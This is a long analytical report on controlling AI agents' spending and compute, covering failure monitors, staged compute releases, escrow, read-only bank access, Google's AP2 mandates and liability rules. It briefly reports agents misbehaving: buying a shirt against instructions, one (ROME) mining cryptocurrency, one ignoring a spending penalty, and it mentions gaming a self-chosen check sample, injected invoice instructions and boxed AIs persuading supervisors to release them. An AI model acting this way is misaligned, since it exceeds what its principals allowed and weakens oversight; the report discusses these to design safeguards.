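A study of software repair provides some measured values for these probabilities. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to read a coding agent's recent steps and stop runs that looked likely to fail. They could adjust its strictness. The table applies their results for the model Qwen3.6-27B to the archive. Their rates cover whole runs, so the last column assumes that the archive's two checks are equally good and together catch the share shown.

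| Sound runs stopped (target) | Failing runs caught | Expected loss on a runaway archive run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | $745 |
| 10% | 45.5% | $666 |
| 25% | 68.3% | $539 |

These checks are worth having only if runaway runs are common enough. Suppose, as before, that a finished index is worth $2,000 and half an index is worth nothing. Stopping a sound run on poor scans then costs the company about $1,500, after subtracting the money it no longer has to spend. At the 5 per cent setting, the checks cost $75 per sound run and save $155 per runaway run, so they save money overall only if at least about a third of runs are runaways. At the 25 per cent setting, at least about half of runs would have to be runaways.

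Those figures apply only if stopped runs are never restarted. Wang and colleagues also restarted the stopped runs, letting the new attempt use the code changes from the first. At the 25 per cent setting, only 8.8 per cent of the wrongly stopped runs then failed, compared with 27.5 per cent when the agent started from scratch. The share of all problems solved rose from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent, while token use rose by 44 per cent. If the archive agent could likewise reuse its finished entries after a stop, the company would lose only about 2 per cent of its sound runs, but would have to pay for the second attempts.

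An error rate measured on one kind of job may not hold for another. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) set a similar monitor to stop at most 5 per cent of successful runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it stopped 1 per cent of successful runs on one set of software problems and 28 per cent on another.

The check also costs money. Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge 425 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other monitor in the study, but its judgements cost $127 and raised the total cost per solved problem by 35 per cent. The small monitor cost 44 cents on the same runs and caught none of the failures.

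### Checking finished work

These monitors must predict from an agent's behaviour whether a repair will eventually work. The archive company has better evidence because, at each check, someone can read the part of the index built so far.

Say an employee checks 50 entries at random and stops the run if more than three are wrong. If one in ten of the agent's entries is wrong, the check stops the run 75 per cent of the time. If one in fifty is wrong, it stops the run about 2 per cent of the time. With r at 0.75, the expected loss on a bad run falls to $375. Checking 100 entries and allowing five mistakes raises r to 0.94 and lowers the loss to $313, with no more false stops. At a minute an entry and $60 an hour, the smaller check costs $50 and the larger $100.

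This works only if the employee picks the entries after the agent has written them. An agent that could choose the sample, or read the correct answers beforehand, could pass with a poor index.

The company will take much longer to learn how often its own checks stop sound runs. Ruan and colleagues calculate that it takes 149 sound runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that a set of checks passes at least 98 per cent of them, even if the checks stop none of the 149. Showing that the checks pass at least 99 per cent takes 299 runs.

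### Computing time in blocks

ACCESS, a United States programme that gives researchers time on publicly funded computers, already releases computing power in stages. Small and medium-sized projects get half their computing credits at the start and can request the other half with a progress report of up to three pages. The report covers the work so far, how the computers supported it, any publications in progress, and how the researchers will use the remaining credits to complete the project.

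ACCESS's *Use credits* lists ceilings of 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits for the three levels. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* equates a credit with roughly one hour on one processor core. At the lowest level, a researcher gets 200,000 credits immediately and the rest after what the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* calls "a simple project update".

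ACCESS serves human researchers, and its method would need changes to suit an agent. Reviewers usually take up to two weeks, which is acceptable for a research grant but too slow for an index due on Friday. They also rely on the researcher's own account of the work, which is probably safe enough with people who have a reputation to protect and will want more computing time later.

For the archive agent, automatic tests could replace the report. The 110 machine-hours needed for poor scans would become five blocks of 22 hours, each costing $44. Staff would type out 20 scanned pages in advance and keep the typed copies where the agent can't read them. At the end of each block, a program outside the agent would compare the machines' text with the typed copies and count how many new pages were ready. If the results were good enough, the cloud provider would start the next block. Otherwise the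 machines would save their work and shut down.

Idle machines still cost money, so the holder should run the test shortly before a block ends, or switch the machines off until the result arrives.

### Who decides that the condition is met?

"Payment on delivery" means little until someone decides what counts as delivery. Mohammadkhani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence, each with its own time for objections:

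| What triggers payment | Time to object | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A result that the blockchain can verify itself | None | Digital assets |
| A signed record that the seller's system reported delivery | About 24 hours | Parcels, travel |
| The seller's own signed statement | About 72 hours | Repairs, custom orders |
| The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

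Most physical goods and travel fall in the second row, where the evidence is weaker than it looks. The record is permanent and shows who made it, but, as Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the parcel left the warehouse. The buyer can compare it with the carrier's records. The archive index belongs in the last row because its value depends on its quality.

*TessPay* (2026) proposes requiring stronger evidence: the escrow pays only if the agent produces cryptographic proof that it carried out the task. This would expose an agent that claimed to have processed files it never opened, but it would not show that the entries were accurate, since an agent can carry out every step and still misread the scans.

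Someone therefore has to judge the quality of the work. In many of these systems, a third-party evaluator does this, often another agent. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in agent commerce, warns that a provider might bribe the evaluator, secretly control it, or flood the pool with fake evaluators. Even an honest evaluator may have a reason to approve. In Crapis and colleagues' published sample code, the evaluator's fee comes out of the provider's payment if it accepts the work. If it rejects the work, the client gets a full refund and the evaluator gets nothing. Paying the evaluator the same fee for either decision would remove that incentive.

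The holder can still use the agent's own warnings that it can't finish. In tests by Lin and colleagues, models declared the task impossible at some point in 37 to 58 per cent of the runs that later failed. On successful runs, they did so in only 2 to 7 per cent of their estimates.

### Proof that arrives after the money has gone

Even good evidence is of limited use if it comes too late. Popov, in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, describes a brand that gives an AI advertising agent $200,000. The agent starts moving $1,000 an hour into a new mix of television and retail advertising. The first sales figures reliable enough to judge the change arrive after 48 hours. By then the agent has committed $48,000 to it without exceeding its budget.

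Popov calls this the proof gap. It equals the hourly spending multiplied by the delay, so a cap on the whole campaign doesn't limit it. He recommends a separate risk budget, which limits what the agent can spend on an untested change before showing evidence or getting new approval. In his example, an agent spending $1,000 an hour would reach its $12,000 limit after 12 hours and wait another 36 for the results. It could also spend $250 an hour and keep the test running for the full 48 hours. Either way, the smaller test produces less data, so the brand may learn less.

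Popov sets three rules for the risk budget. First, everyone must agree on the evidence before the spending starts, and the agent's own confidence doesn't count as evidence. Second, the waiting time must suit the goal, because two days is too short to judge a campaign meant to produce results over months. If the evidence is late, the agent pauses. Third, the agent must gain nothing by using up the risk budget, and must not be able to reset it by moving the money to another channel or a second agent.

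The agent in the archive example may also have to wait for its work to be checked. Suppose it spends $30 an hour on tokens and machines and reaches its second check at six in the evening, but the employee who reads the sample arrives at nine the next morning. If the agent kept working, it would spend $450 overnight, more than the last instalment. The company could let it continue with a small allowance, perhaps $60, and have it pause when that runs out.

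Escrow can return only the money it still holds. Once the agent has used tokens or machine time, the company has to pay for them, whatever the morning's check finds. For money already spent, Popov proposes a guarantee, in which another party agrees in advance to cover a defined loss. TikTok, for example, gives some advertisers credits when their return falls below 90 per cent of the daily target, though TikTok measures the return itself and excludes many cases. A guarantee doesn't improve spending decisions, so Popov would keep the risk budget the same size with or without one. He also points out that a vendor paid a share of the spending earns less whenever its agent pauses, so it has little incentive to build an agent that waits for proof.

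## When should an agent have no authority to spend or obtain compute?

Hard limits, approval gates and staged releases all let the agent spend something. Under full restriction, the agent can read files and accounts, make plans and propose purchases, but a person makes every purchase and starts every machine.

Under full restriction, an employee pays and the agent never has a card number, whereas with an approval gate such as Stripe's wallet, the agent completes the purchase itself once the manager has approved it. An agent with a zero balance isn't fully restricted, because it still has a working way to pay. If somebody adds $500 to the account, the agent can spend it without asking anyone.

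Many coding agents have a "plan mode", in which the agent proposes a strategy before it changes or runs anything. NERSC, a US national supercomputing centre, recommends this mode for difficult jobs. The agent is fully restricted only while it is planning, because it can usually carry out the plan once the user accepts it.

### Banks that let agents look but not pay

In October 2026 several large American banks restricted their customers' agents, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, an assistant that can shop and manage money. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab block outside agents from moving money. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* quotes Citi's rule that agents may not "log into a customer's account or transact directly". JPMorgan and Citi customers can still give an agent read-only access to account information through approved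 data-sharing services. Schwab is building a similar connection, according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

Other banks chose different designs. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account. That is closer to an approval gate. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, Wells Fargo allows agents but warns that it may treat their requests as the customer's own. It also keeps the right to block particular tools.

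Banks have a commercial reason to keep agents out of customers' accounts. American checking accounts pay 0.1 per cent on average, and an agent could move spare cash into accounts that pay 3.3 to 5 per cent. The Paypers cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3 per cent on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. Banks would therefore gain from a ban even if agents never made a mistake, so the bans are weak evidence that agents are dangerous.

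OpenAI also made its finance tool read-only, even though it has no deposits to protect. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can review a user's spending and plan a budget, but it can't move money, pay bills or make trades. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google and Anthropic have also introduced read-only finance tools.

Kiplinger passes on similar advice for consumers from Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag. He recommends giving AI read-only access, and also suggests a separate checking account with a small balance that the agent can use. Unlike read-only access, the separate account lets the agent spend money, with the balance as a hard limit.

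### Computers that only people may start

Some research centres give agents no authority to obtain computing power. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, tells its scientists to have AI tools write the script for a series of jobs, but not to let the tools submit or manage the jobs directly. A person can then review the script before it runs on the shared machines. CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, likewise wants agents to prepare and troubleshoot jobs but not to run the scientific work.

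The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* allows an agent to execute commands that the user has reviewed and approved, but prohibits it from submitting jobs independently, running unattended or starting sub-agents. By contrast, Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* lets agents work on Purdue University's machines and holds the user accountable for everything the agents do.

A company can get part of the same protection by running the agent on one machine and giving it no account to rent more. At $2 an hour, the machine costs at most $1,440 in a 30-day month. The agent can still misuse the machine, for instance by mining cryptocurrency, as ROME did. Strictly speaking, this setup puts a hard limit on the machines the agent can use but leaves it some authority over compute, because it still starts its own jobs.

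### Reasons to withhold all authority

The permanence of a loss doesn't by itself justify denying an agent all authority to spend. Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of the financial planning company Wealth.com, observes in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that a wire transfer has no undo button, but a permanent loss can be small. The archive company may never recover $120 paid for the wrong register, and it can easily absorb that loss. The case for denying authority is much stronger when no limit can cap the loss, for example when an agent can borrow money or sign a long lease.

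An agent that logs in with a customer's password has the same problem. As National Law Review explains, the bank's systems can't distinguish it from the customer, so it has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own. The bank can't give such an agent a $500 allowance and has to either block it or let it do everything the customer can.

Banks could build a better way for agents to use customer accounts. In ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026), Theo Wasserberg of the financial software company Embat points out that businesses have long let other people use their accounts under mandates with set limits, dual approvals and a record of who authorised what, and he wants the same for agents. Embat may well profit from such a system, but businesses do already use these mandates, and a bank that could enforce one on an agent would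 have less reason to refuse every payment.

A second reason is that nobody yet knows how a new agent will behave. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* bans autonomous work because agents may act unpredictably, get around safeguards, or do things that are hard to reconstruct afterwards. Safeguards written only into the agent's prompt don't count as human oversight under the policy.

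JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) reserves the strictest controls for agents that read untrusted material, have access to sensitive data and can act on the outside world. Removing the ability to act makes the other two less dangerous. If one of the archive's scanned invoices contained hidden instructions to pay a stranger, an agent with no means of payment could at worst propose the payment.

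This reason weakens as the agent builds up a record. Amazon Web Services (AWS) followed roughly that path with AWS DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in customers' systems. According to Takayama (2026), *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, earlier updates to the agent's permissions all concerned read access, and AWS let it make changes in August 2026.

The third reason is that the approver can't judge the requests. A gate is close to a formality if its approver misses as much as Anthropic's testers did. Full restriction helps here only if it brings in a better judge, such as a purchasing clerk who knows that the suppliers are German. Giving the same manager a payment form instead of an approve button doesn't help, because the manager knows no more than before.

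### Oracles and boxes

Researchers discussed this kind of restriction long before agents could buy things. They were worried about AI far more capable than people, and some proposed an "oracle", a confined AI that only answers questions. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that oracles may be safer than other kinds of advanced AI. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) lists some proposed controls, such as giving the oracle no means of acting physically on the world, or letting it answer only yes or no. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also discusses limiting an AI's resources by running it on slow hardware or with little memory, an early version of restricting an agent to a single fixed machine.

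The main weakness is that an AI's answers also affect the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined AI might persuade its controllers to give it more control. In informal role-playing games, people who played the AI surprisingly often talked their supervisors into releasing them.

The archive agent can cause a loss without such skill. If it recommends the French register and the employee buys it, the company loses $120, just as if the agent had paid. ChatGPT's finance tool can explain why a user might move idle cash to a better account, and a user who follows the advice will move the money.

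The *AGI Safety Literature Review* says confinement may be infeasible for a highly intelligent AI but could be useful for more limited ones. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers don't consider confinement an ideal long-term solution. Both views are consistent with a restriction that a company imposes on a new agent and later relaxes.

### Copying out the agent's proposals

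Under full restriction, only a person can make the payments an agent proposes, but a tired person may carry out a proposal as carelessly as they would click "approve". Neither Anthropic's testers nor the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study had to carry out the actions they judged, so we can't tell from their error rates whether carrying out an action makes people more careful.

Whether an employee catches an agent's mistaken choice of product probably depends on what the agent hands over. Suppose the job needs a register of German companies, but the agent picks one that covers French companies. An employee who has to find that register on the seller's website may notice the mistake, but one who receives a link to a filled shopping basket will probably just pay. The agent could instead describe what the job needs, such as "a register of German companies, for up to $150", and leave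 the employee to find the product. This takes longer, but it makes the employee's search a second check on the purchase.

Scripts raise the same problem. Fred Hutch expects its rule to ensure that a person reviews each workflow, but the rule only ensures that a person can. Someone who glances at a script of a thousand jobs and starts it has approved them all at once.

Barring an agent from spending can be worse in one respect than requiring approval for each purchase, because an employee may then buy things on its behalf. An agent with a single-use card for $120 can't spend $1,200, but an employee with an ordinary company card can mistype the amount or buy ten copies. The employee's card therefore needs its own limit.

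But even a careless person slows the spending. An employee making the accounting agent's calls by hand, at one a minute, would have spent about $200 in an hour instead of $50,000, and would surely have wondered why the calls never stopped.

### Borrowed passwords

People who find a restriction inconvenient may get around it by giving the agent their own credentials. Many Claude Code users had already turned off approval prompts. Giving an agent a bank username and password is riskier, and some customers have done so, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Some agents then reportedly attempted things the customers hadn't asked for. There are no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way.

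National Law Review reports that Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts by unauthorised agents a week, which is few for a large brokerage. The reports also don't establish that restrictions caused customers to share their passwords. Some may have done so because it was the easiest option. But if a bank only lets outside agents read accounts, a customer who wants an agent to pay bills has no approved way to arrange it.

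The customer also bears more of the risk. Under JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect in January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. TechRadar reports that Citi has made customers responsible for their agents' actions too.

In a company, working around the rule could easily cost more than the spending the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose an employee is tired of starting machines for the archive agent and gives it the company's cloud password at six in the evening. If the agent rents 50 machines at $2 an hour, the bill will be $1,500 by nine the next morning. A hard limit of $500 would have prevented most of that loss. The employee may also forget to withdraw the access when the job is done. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says that people widen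 an agent's permissions to solve one problem and never narrow them again.

This objection is most serious for a company whose staff have powerful credentials and urgent deadlines. The company can make passwords harder to share, but it should also give staff a legitimate way to make small purchases, such as a prepaid card with $50 on it. This lifts the full restriction on small purchases in order to keep it on large ones.

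### What an agent can still do

An agent can do many useful tasks without permission to spend. One customer of Grasshopper Bank's *Your Bank. Your AI. Your Insights*, a read-only connection for AI assistants, had Claude compile an annual profit-and-loss statement from several accounts. Another reported that checking the company's cash took about a minute instead of at least five. Both examples come from testimonials the bank picked to promote its service.

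Diagnosing a fault can also take longer than fixing it. AWS reported that the audiobook company Audible, using an AWS DevOps agent that could not yet make changes, resolved incidents in a median of 8.5 minutes and was faster than people alone in 81 per cent of cases. AWS sells the agent, and the figures come from a customer it chose to feature.

At the other extreme, some tasks consist of making purchases or adding machines. Full restriction defeats the purpose of delegating them, because either the decisions can't wait for a person or there are so many that the person ends up doing the job.

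| Effect of full restriction | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Sorting transactions, finding duplicate subscriptions, diagnosing a fault, writing a script | The product is information or a draft |
| Slowed | Indexing the archive, booking a trip, running a planned series of jobs | The few purchases or starts can wait |
| Defeated | Moving spare cash every day, adding servers during a surge in traffic, running hundreds of experiments that each depend on the last | The decisions are too urgent or too many |

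The archive index belongs in the middle row, even if the scans are poor. Suppose the work needs 110 machine-hours on five machines, split into five equal blocks, and an employee who works from nine to six has to start each block. Running without interruption, the machines would take 22 hours and finish at seven the next morning. Even if the employee starts each block promptly, the fourth has to wait overnight, and the work finishes just before six the next evening, about 11 hours later. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how much of the employee's time it takes and how long it delays the work.

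If the job had 500 blocks, it would move to the bottom row, unless the agent could write one script for all of them and the employee ran it. The same method works for some of the other defeated tasks. An agent can draft a rule that adds up to five servers when traffic passes a certain level, and once a person has approved and installed it, ordinary software can apply it at three in the morning. The method doesn't work when each purchase needs fresh judgement, such as bidding for used equipment at a live auction. In that case, the company has to give the agent some authority or have a person bid.

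## Who should hold the limit?

Any agent allowed to spend needs someone to enforce its limit. For the archive agent, this could be the manager who wants the index, the company's finance department, the agent's developer, a bank or card network, a wallet provider such as Stripe, a cloud provider, or a trustee whose duties a court can enforce. The ideal holder would know what each purchase is for, be able to stop it, answer quickly and gain nothing from extra spending, but none of these candidates meets all four conditions.

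| Holder | What it sees | What it can stop | How fast it answers | What it gains from more spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The purpose of the job | Anything that needs the user's approval | Minutes to a day | Nothing, unless someone else pays |
| Employer | Spending by all its agents | Company cards and accounts | Seconds by software, hours by a person | Nothing |
| Agent's developer | Instructions and steps, if it hosts the agent | The agent itself | Seconds | Token fees, sometimes commission |
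| Bank or card network | Amount, seller and time | Payments on its own cards or accounts | Seconds | Payment fees |
| Wallet provider | The payment and the agent's explanation | Payments through the wallet | Seconds by rule, longer if a person must approve | Payment fees |
| Cloud provider | Use of its machines | The machines it rents out | Seconds to hours | Rent |
| Trustee | Whatever the trust's terms require | The money it holds | Days | Nothing, if its fee is fixed |

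The manager is the most likely to notice a French register, because they know that the suppliers are German. But they also want the index by Friday and don't pay for it personally. The finance department has less reason to approve extra spending. It can also see the total across all agents, which matters because forty agents that each stay within $500 can still spend $20,000 together.

The developer can usually see best what the agent was told and what it did, but it also clearly benefits when the agent spends more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping* (2026), OpenAI's first shopping feature charged merchants 4 per cent of each sale. OpenAI would have earned $4.80 on a $120 register, even if it was the wrong one for the buyer. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. In June, Visa added its payment network to ChatGPT,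 with spending limits, approval steps and approved merchants. The two companies have not disclosed the fees.

Visa's *Security and Trust* advertises a real-time check of each agent purchase against the customer's rules. But a bank can apply special rules to agents only if it knows that an agent is paying. In Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, executives at several large banks say that spotting agents is difficult or impossible.

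A wallet provider can know more about a purchase. Stripe's Link wallet uses tokens from Visa and Mastercard in place of the card number, according to *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian account of Wall Street Journal reporting. These tokens can include the products the user wants, the spending limit and how far the user trusts the agent. Where the tokens don't work, Link uses single-use cards, which merchants dislike because they can carry higher fees and make returns harder to process. Harder returns are a drawback when the agent has bought the wrong thing.

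A trustee has a legal duty to manage the money for someone else's benefit, and a court can make the trustee pay for breaking it. This is the strongest protection against a holder with its own interests, but it is slow and expensive. It makes little sense for a $500 index, although it might suit a large fund that an agent draws on for years. Regulators could instead put a similar duty on the platforms. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is considering whether anyone who accesses financial data on a consumer's behalf should have a fiduciary duty to put that consumer's interests first.

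### The payment and the instruction

The bank's main weakness as holder of the limit is that it sees the payment but not the instruction behind it. If the archive agent buys the French register, the bank sees $120 going to a legitimate seller of company data. Mastercard makes the same point in its marketing: "Credentials can be valid, but still misaligned with intent."

Other companies involved in a purchase each see a different part of it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's developer has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

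Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to make that connection with signed records called mandates. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the archive agent could buy the register while the manager is away, as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One limits what it may buy, and the other limits what it may pay.
2. The manager reads and signs them on a "Trusted Surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. The mandates include the agent's public key, so that no other program can use them.
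3. The agent chooses a register, and the seller signs a description of the exact order.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that order. A hash, which is a short code that changes if any detail of the order changes, ties them to the seller's description.
5. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment against the manager's limits and, if it passes, gives the agent a payment credential to use with the seller.
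6. The seller checks the order and returns a receipt for it. The seller's payment processor returns a signed receipt for the payment.

If the manager is present, they approve the exact order. Whether or not the manager is present, the seller and the payment companies must run their checks in ordinary code, because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker.

Mandates are much better evidence than a card statement. They could show that the manager approved "a company register for up to $150" and that the agent bought one for $120. They would not help with the French register unless the manager had also limited the country. In AP2, the agent works out what the user wants and then drafts the mandates, but the specification doesn't cover how it works this out. An agent that has misunderstood the job can write its misunderstanding into the mandate, and a manager in a hurry may sign it, so the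 signature proves what the manager approved but not necessarily what they wanted.

The bank may not see the order either. For privacy, AP2 gives each party only the limits it needs for its own check. The payment companies receive the payment mandate, which contains the hash of the order, and the seller receives the order's mandate. In a dispute, the bank would have to get the order's mandate from the seller or the agent, both of which may have an interest in the outcome. AP2 has no automatic way to request it yet.

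AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is liable. Luitel, writing in August 2026, points out that it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it. AP2 also works only where the seller uses it. A shop that required a mandate would have refused to sell the shirt, because the user never signed one, but a shop that accepts a general login, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, would have no way of knowing about the instruction not to buy.

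Luitel would give every task a reference number that appears in each company's records, and have the retailer check the user's rule at checkout. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require some agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but according to Luitel it would not expressly require records that link up across companies. NIST, the US standards agency, has started with agents that work inside a single organisation and left those that deal with outside companies for later.

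### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

Whoever bears the loss has a reason to check purchases carefully. In the United States this is usually the customer, though it depends on how the agent pays. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, sets out the three main bodies of law that apply.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Once a consumer has given an agent the credentials to pay, the law presumes that a transfer is authorised, even if the agent did something the consumer didn't intend. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The consumer probably has no claim for an unauthorised transfer, because they gave the agent access to the account.

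The Truth in Lending Act, which covers consumer credit cards, gives consumers a little more scope to dispute a charge. A payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers payments that went beyond the agent's instructions. But the consumer can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin warns merchants that customers who merely dislike what the agent chose have a reason to claim that it did not arrive as agreed.

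Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers wire transfers and business payment orders. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to pay even for an order nobody authorised. This rule would apply to the archive company if its agent paid the seller by wire.

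| How the agent pays | Main US rules | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act | The consumer |
| With a consumer's credit card | Truth in Lending Act | The consumer, or the merchant after a successful dispute |
| By wire or business payment order | Article 4A | The customer, if the bank followed the agreed procedure |
| In a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to a currency such as the dollar | No standard dispute procedure | The payer |

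These laws mostly govern dealings between customers and banks, and they leave courts to decide case by case what an agent's developer owes a customer whose agent went too far. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller never said there had to be enough time to make the connection, but anyone would have assumed it.

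Banks have also tightened their own terms. Wells Fargo's, in force since 24 November 2026, make customers responsible for an agent's actions until the bank learns that they have withdrawn the agent's authority. Customers must keep proof of the withdrawal and show it on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. The bank says it can't always see when customers give or withdraw this authority, because they can do so outside its systems. That is a fair description of the problem, but the terms leave customers to deal with it. Bank warnings about customer liability don't automatically override federal consumer law, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

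### The card networks' rules

Card networks moved faster than legislators to set rules for agents' payments. Visa's framework for agents dates from 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Companies that let agents pay must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Complying probably protects them from Visa's fines, but Goodwin notes that customers can still sue them.

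Visa's rules of 24 October make the cardholder responsible for what the agent's provider does and add no new dispute procedure, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* by Chargeflow, which sells tools for fighting disputed charges. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a company newsletter, quotes Visa as holding cardholders responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The newsletter also found no code for agent errors in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides, and no field for the user's instructions. Visa requires companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, so the confirmation might already be gone if the archive company noticed the French register after five months.

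As of April, Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so disputes fell under its ordinary rules. Mastercard has addressed agents through its products instead. CardRates' *When AI Makes the Purchase, Mastercard Wants Proof* describes one that links a customer's instructions to the transaction in a tamper-resistant record.

American Express has promised customers the most protection. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* calls it the only card provider that protects against an agent's wrong purchases. But ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) quotes the company as offering this protection "in the future". It would cover purchases by registered agents that send American Express the customer's authenticated instructions, and customers would have to try returning the goods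 first. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. When American Express published its system for recording instructions in October, nobody was using it yet.

The rules are no clearer in Europe. Chargeflow reports that neither the EU nor the UK has a law in force written for agents' purchases, so general payment law and the card networks' rules apply. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, dated 11 November 2026, would let consumers set how freely an agent may buy, and would fine companies that break the rules up to 6 per cent of turnover. NatWest, a British bank, is among the lenders asking for stronger safeguards. One of the lenders' concerns, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*, is that customers may not know whom to contact when a purchase goes wrong.

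A New York enforcement attorney on a November panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The argument has merit because the developer can see the instruction and change the agent, while the customer often learns of the purchase only afterwards. The rule is easy to apply to the shirt, because the user said not to buy it. With the one-hour connection, the developer would be paying for breaking a condition that nobody stated, and might respond by making the agent ask about everything. A sensible rule would make developers pay when an agent breaches a recorded limit, and leave customers to bear losses from conditions they forgot to mention.

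Until the rules change, the outcome of a dispute will often depend on the evidence. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* observes that the first question in many disputes is whose version of events can be proved. A principal should therefore keep a record of the agent's instructions and limits separate from the developer's records.

### Suppliers of computing power

The company that supplies an agent's computing power can stop the agent altogether, because an AI can't run without compute (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*). If a bank refuses a payment, the agent keeps running and can look for another way to pay. The supplier can also withdraw its approval at any moment, since the agent needs compute at every step, whereas a bank has little control over a payment once it has gone through.

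Suppose a supplier could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At $30 an hour, the archive agent would spend about 29 cents in that time. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour would have spent roughly $490. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and if a person had needed ten minutes to notice the problem, the accounting agent would already have spent more than $8,000. A fast switch therefore needs an automatic trigger, such as a hard limit, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on someone noticing the problem.

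The supplier's power is also incomplete. As with a hard limit, stopping the model leaves subscriptions and machines rented elsewhere running. An agent with money can rent from a competitor, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no outside supplier to stop it. Cloud providers see how busy a machine is but often not why, so useful work on bad scans can look the same to them as an agent stuck in a loop, and they earn rent from both.

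### Agents that hold their own resources

Arbel and colleagues propose nearly the opposite of having an outsider hold the limit. AI agents would run "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which would own money and computing power, make contracts, and sue and be sued in their own names. Each A-corp would have identifiable human owners. It could act only with its digital certificate, which its owners would give to a managing AI. That AI could pass narrower permissions to others.

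The argument is that agents need resources for almost any goal. If an A-corp harms someone and has to pay damages, it has less money and compute left for whatever its managers are trying to achieve. So the managers have a reason to obey the law and supervise the AIs under them, even if they don't care about the law itself. A-corps that supervise badly would lose their resources and eventually disappear. Outside holders control a particular payment or machine, but they can't easily give the agent its own reason to be careful.

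Today's agents probably would not respond in this way. In Ramp Labs' test, the agent kept spending as before when told that each token would lower its score. Competition between A-corps might eventually remove the careless ones, but other people would bear the losses in the meantime. And an A-corp can lose only what it owns. If one with $500 caused a $50,000 loss, 99 per cent of the loss would fall on someone else, unless an insurer paid or a court held the owners responsible. Arbel and colleagues would let courts do this where the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm.

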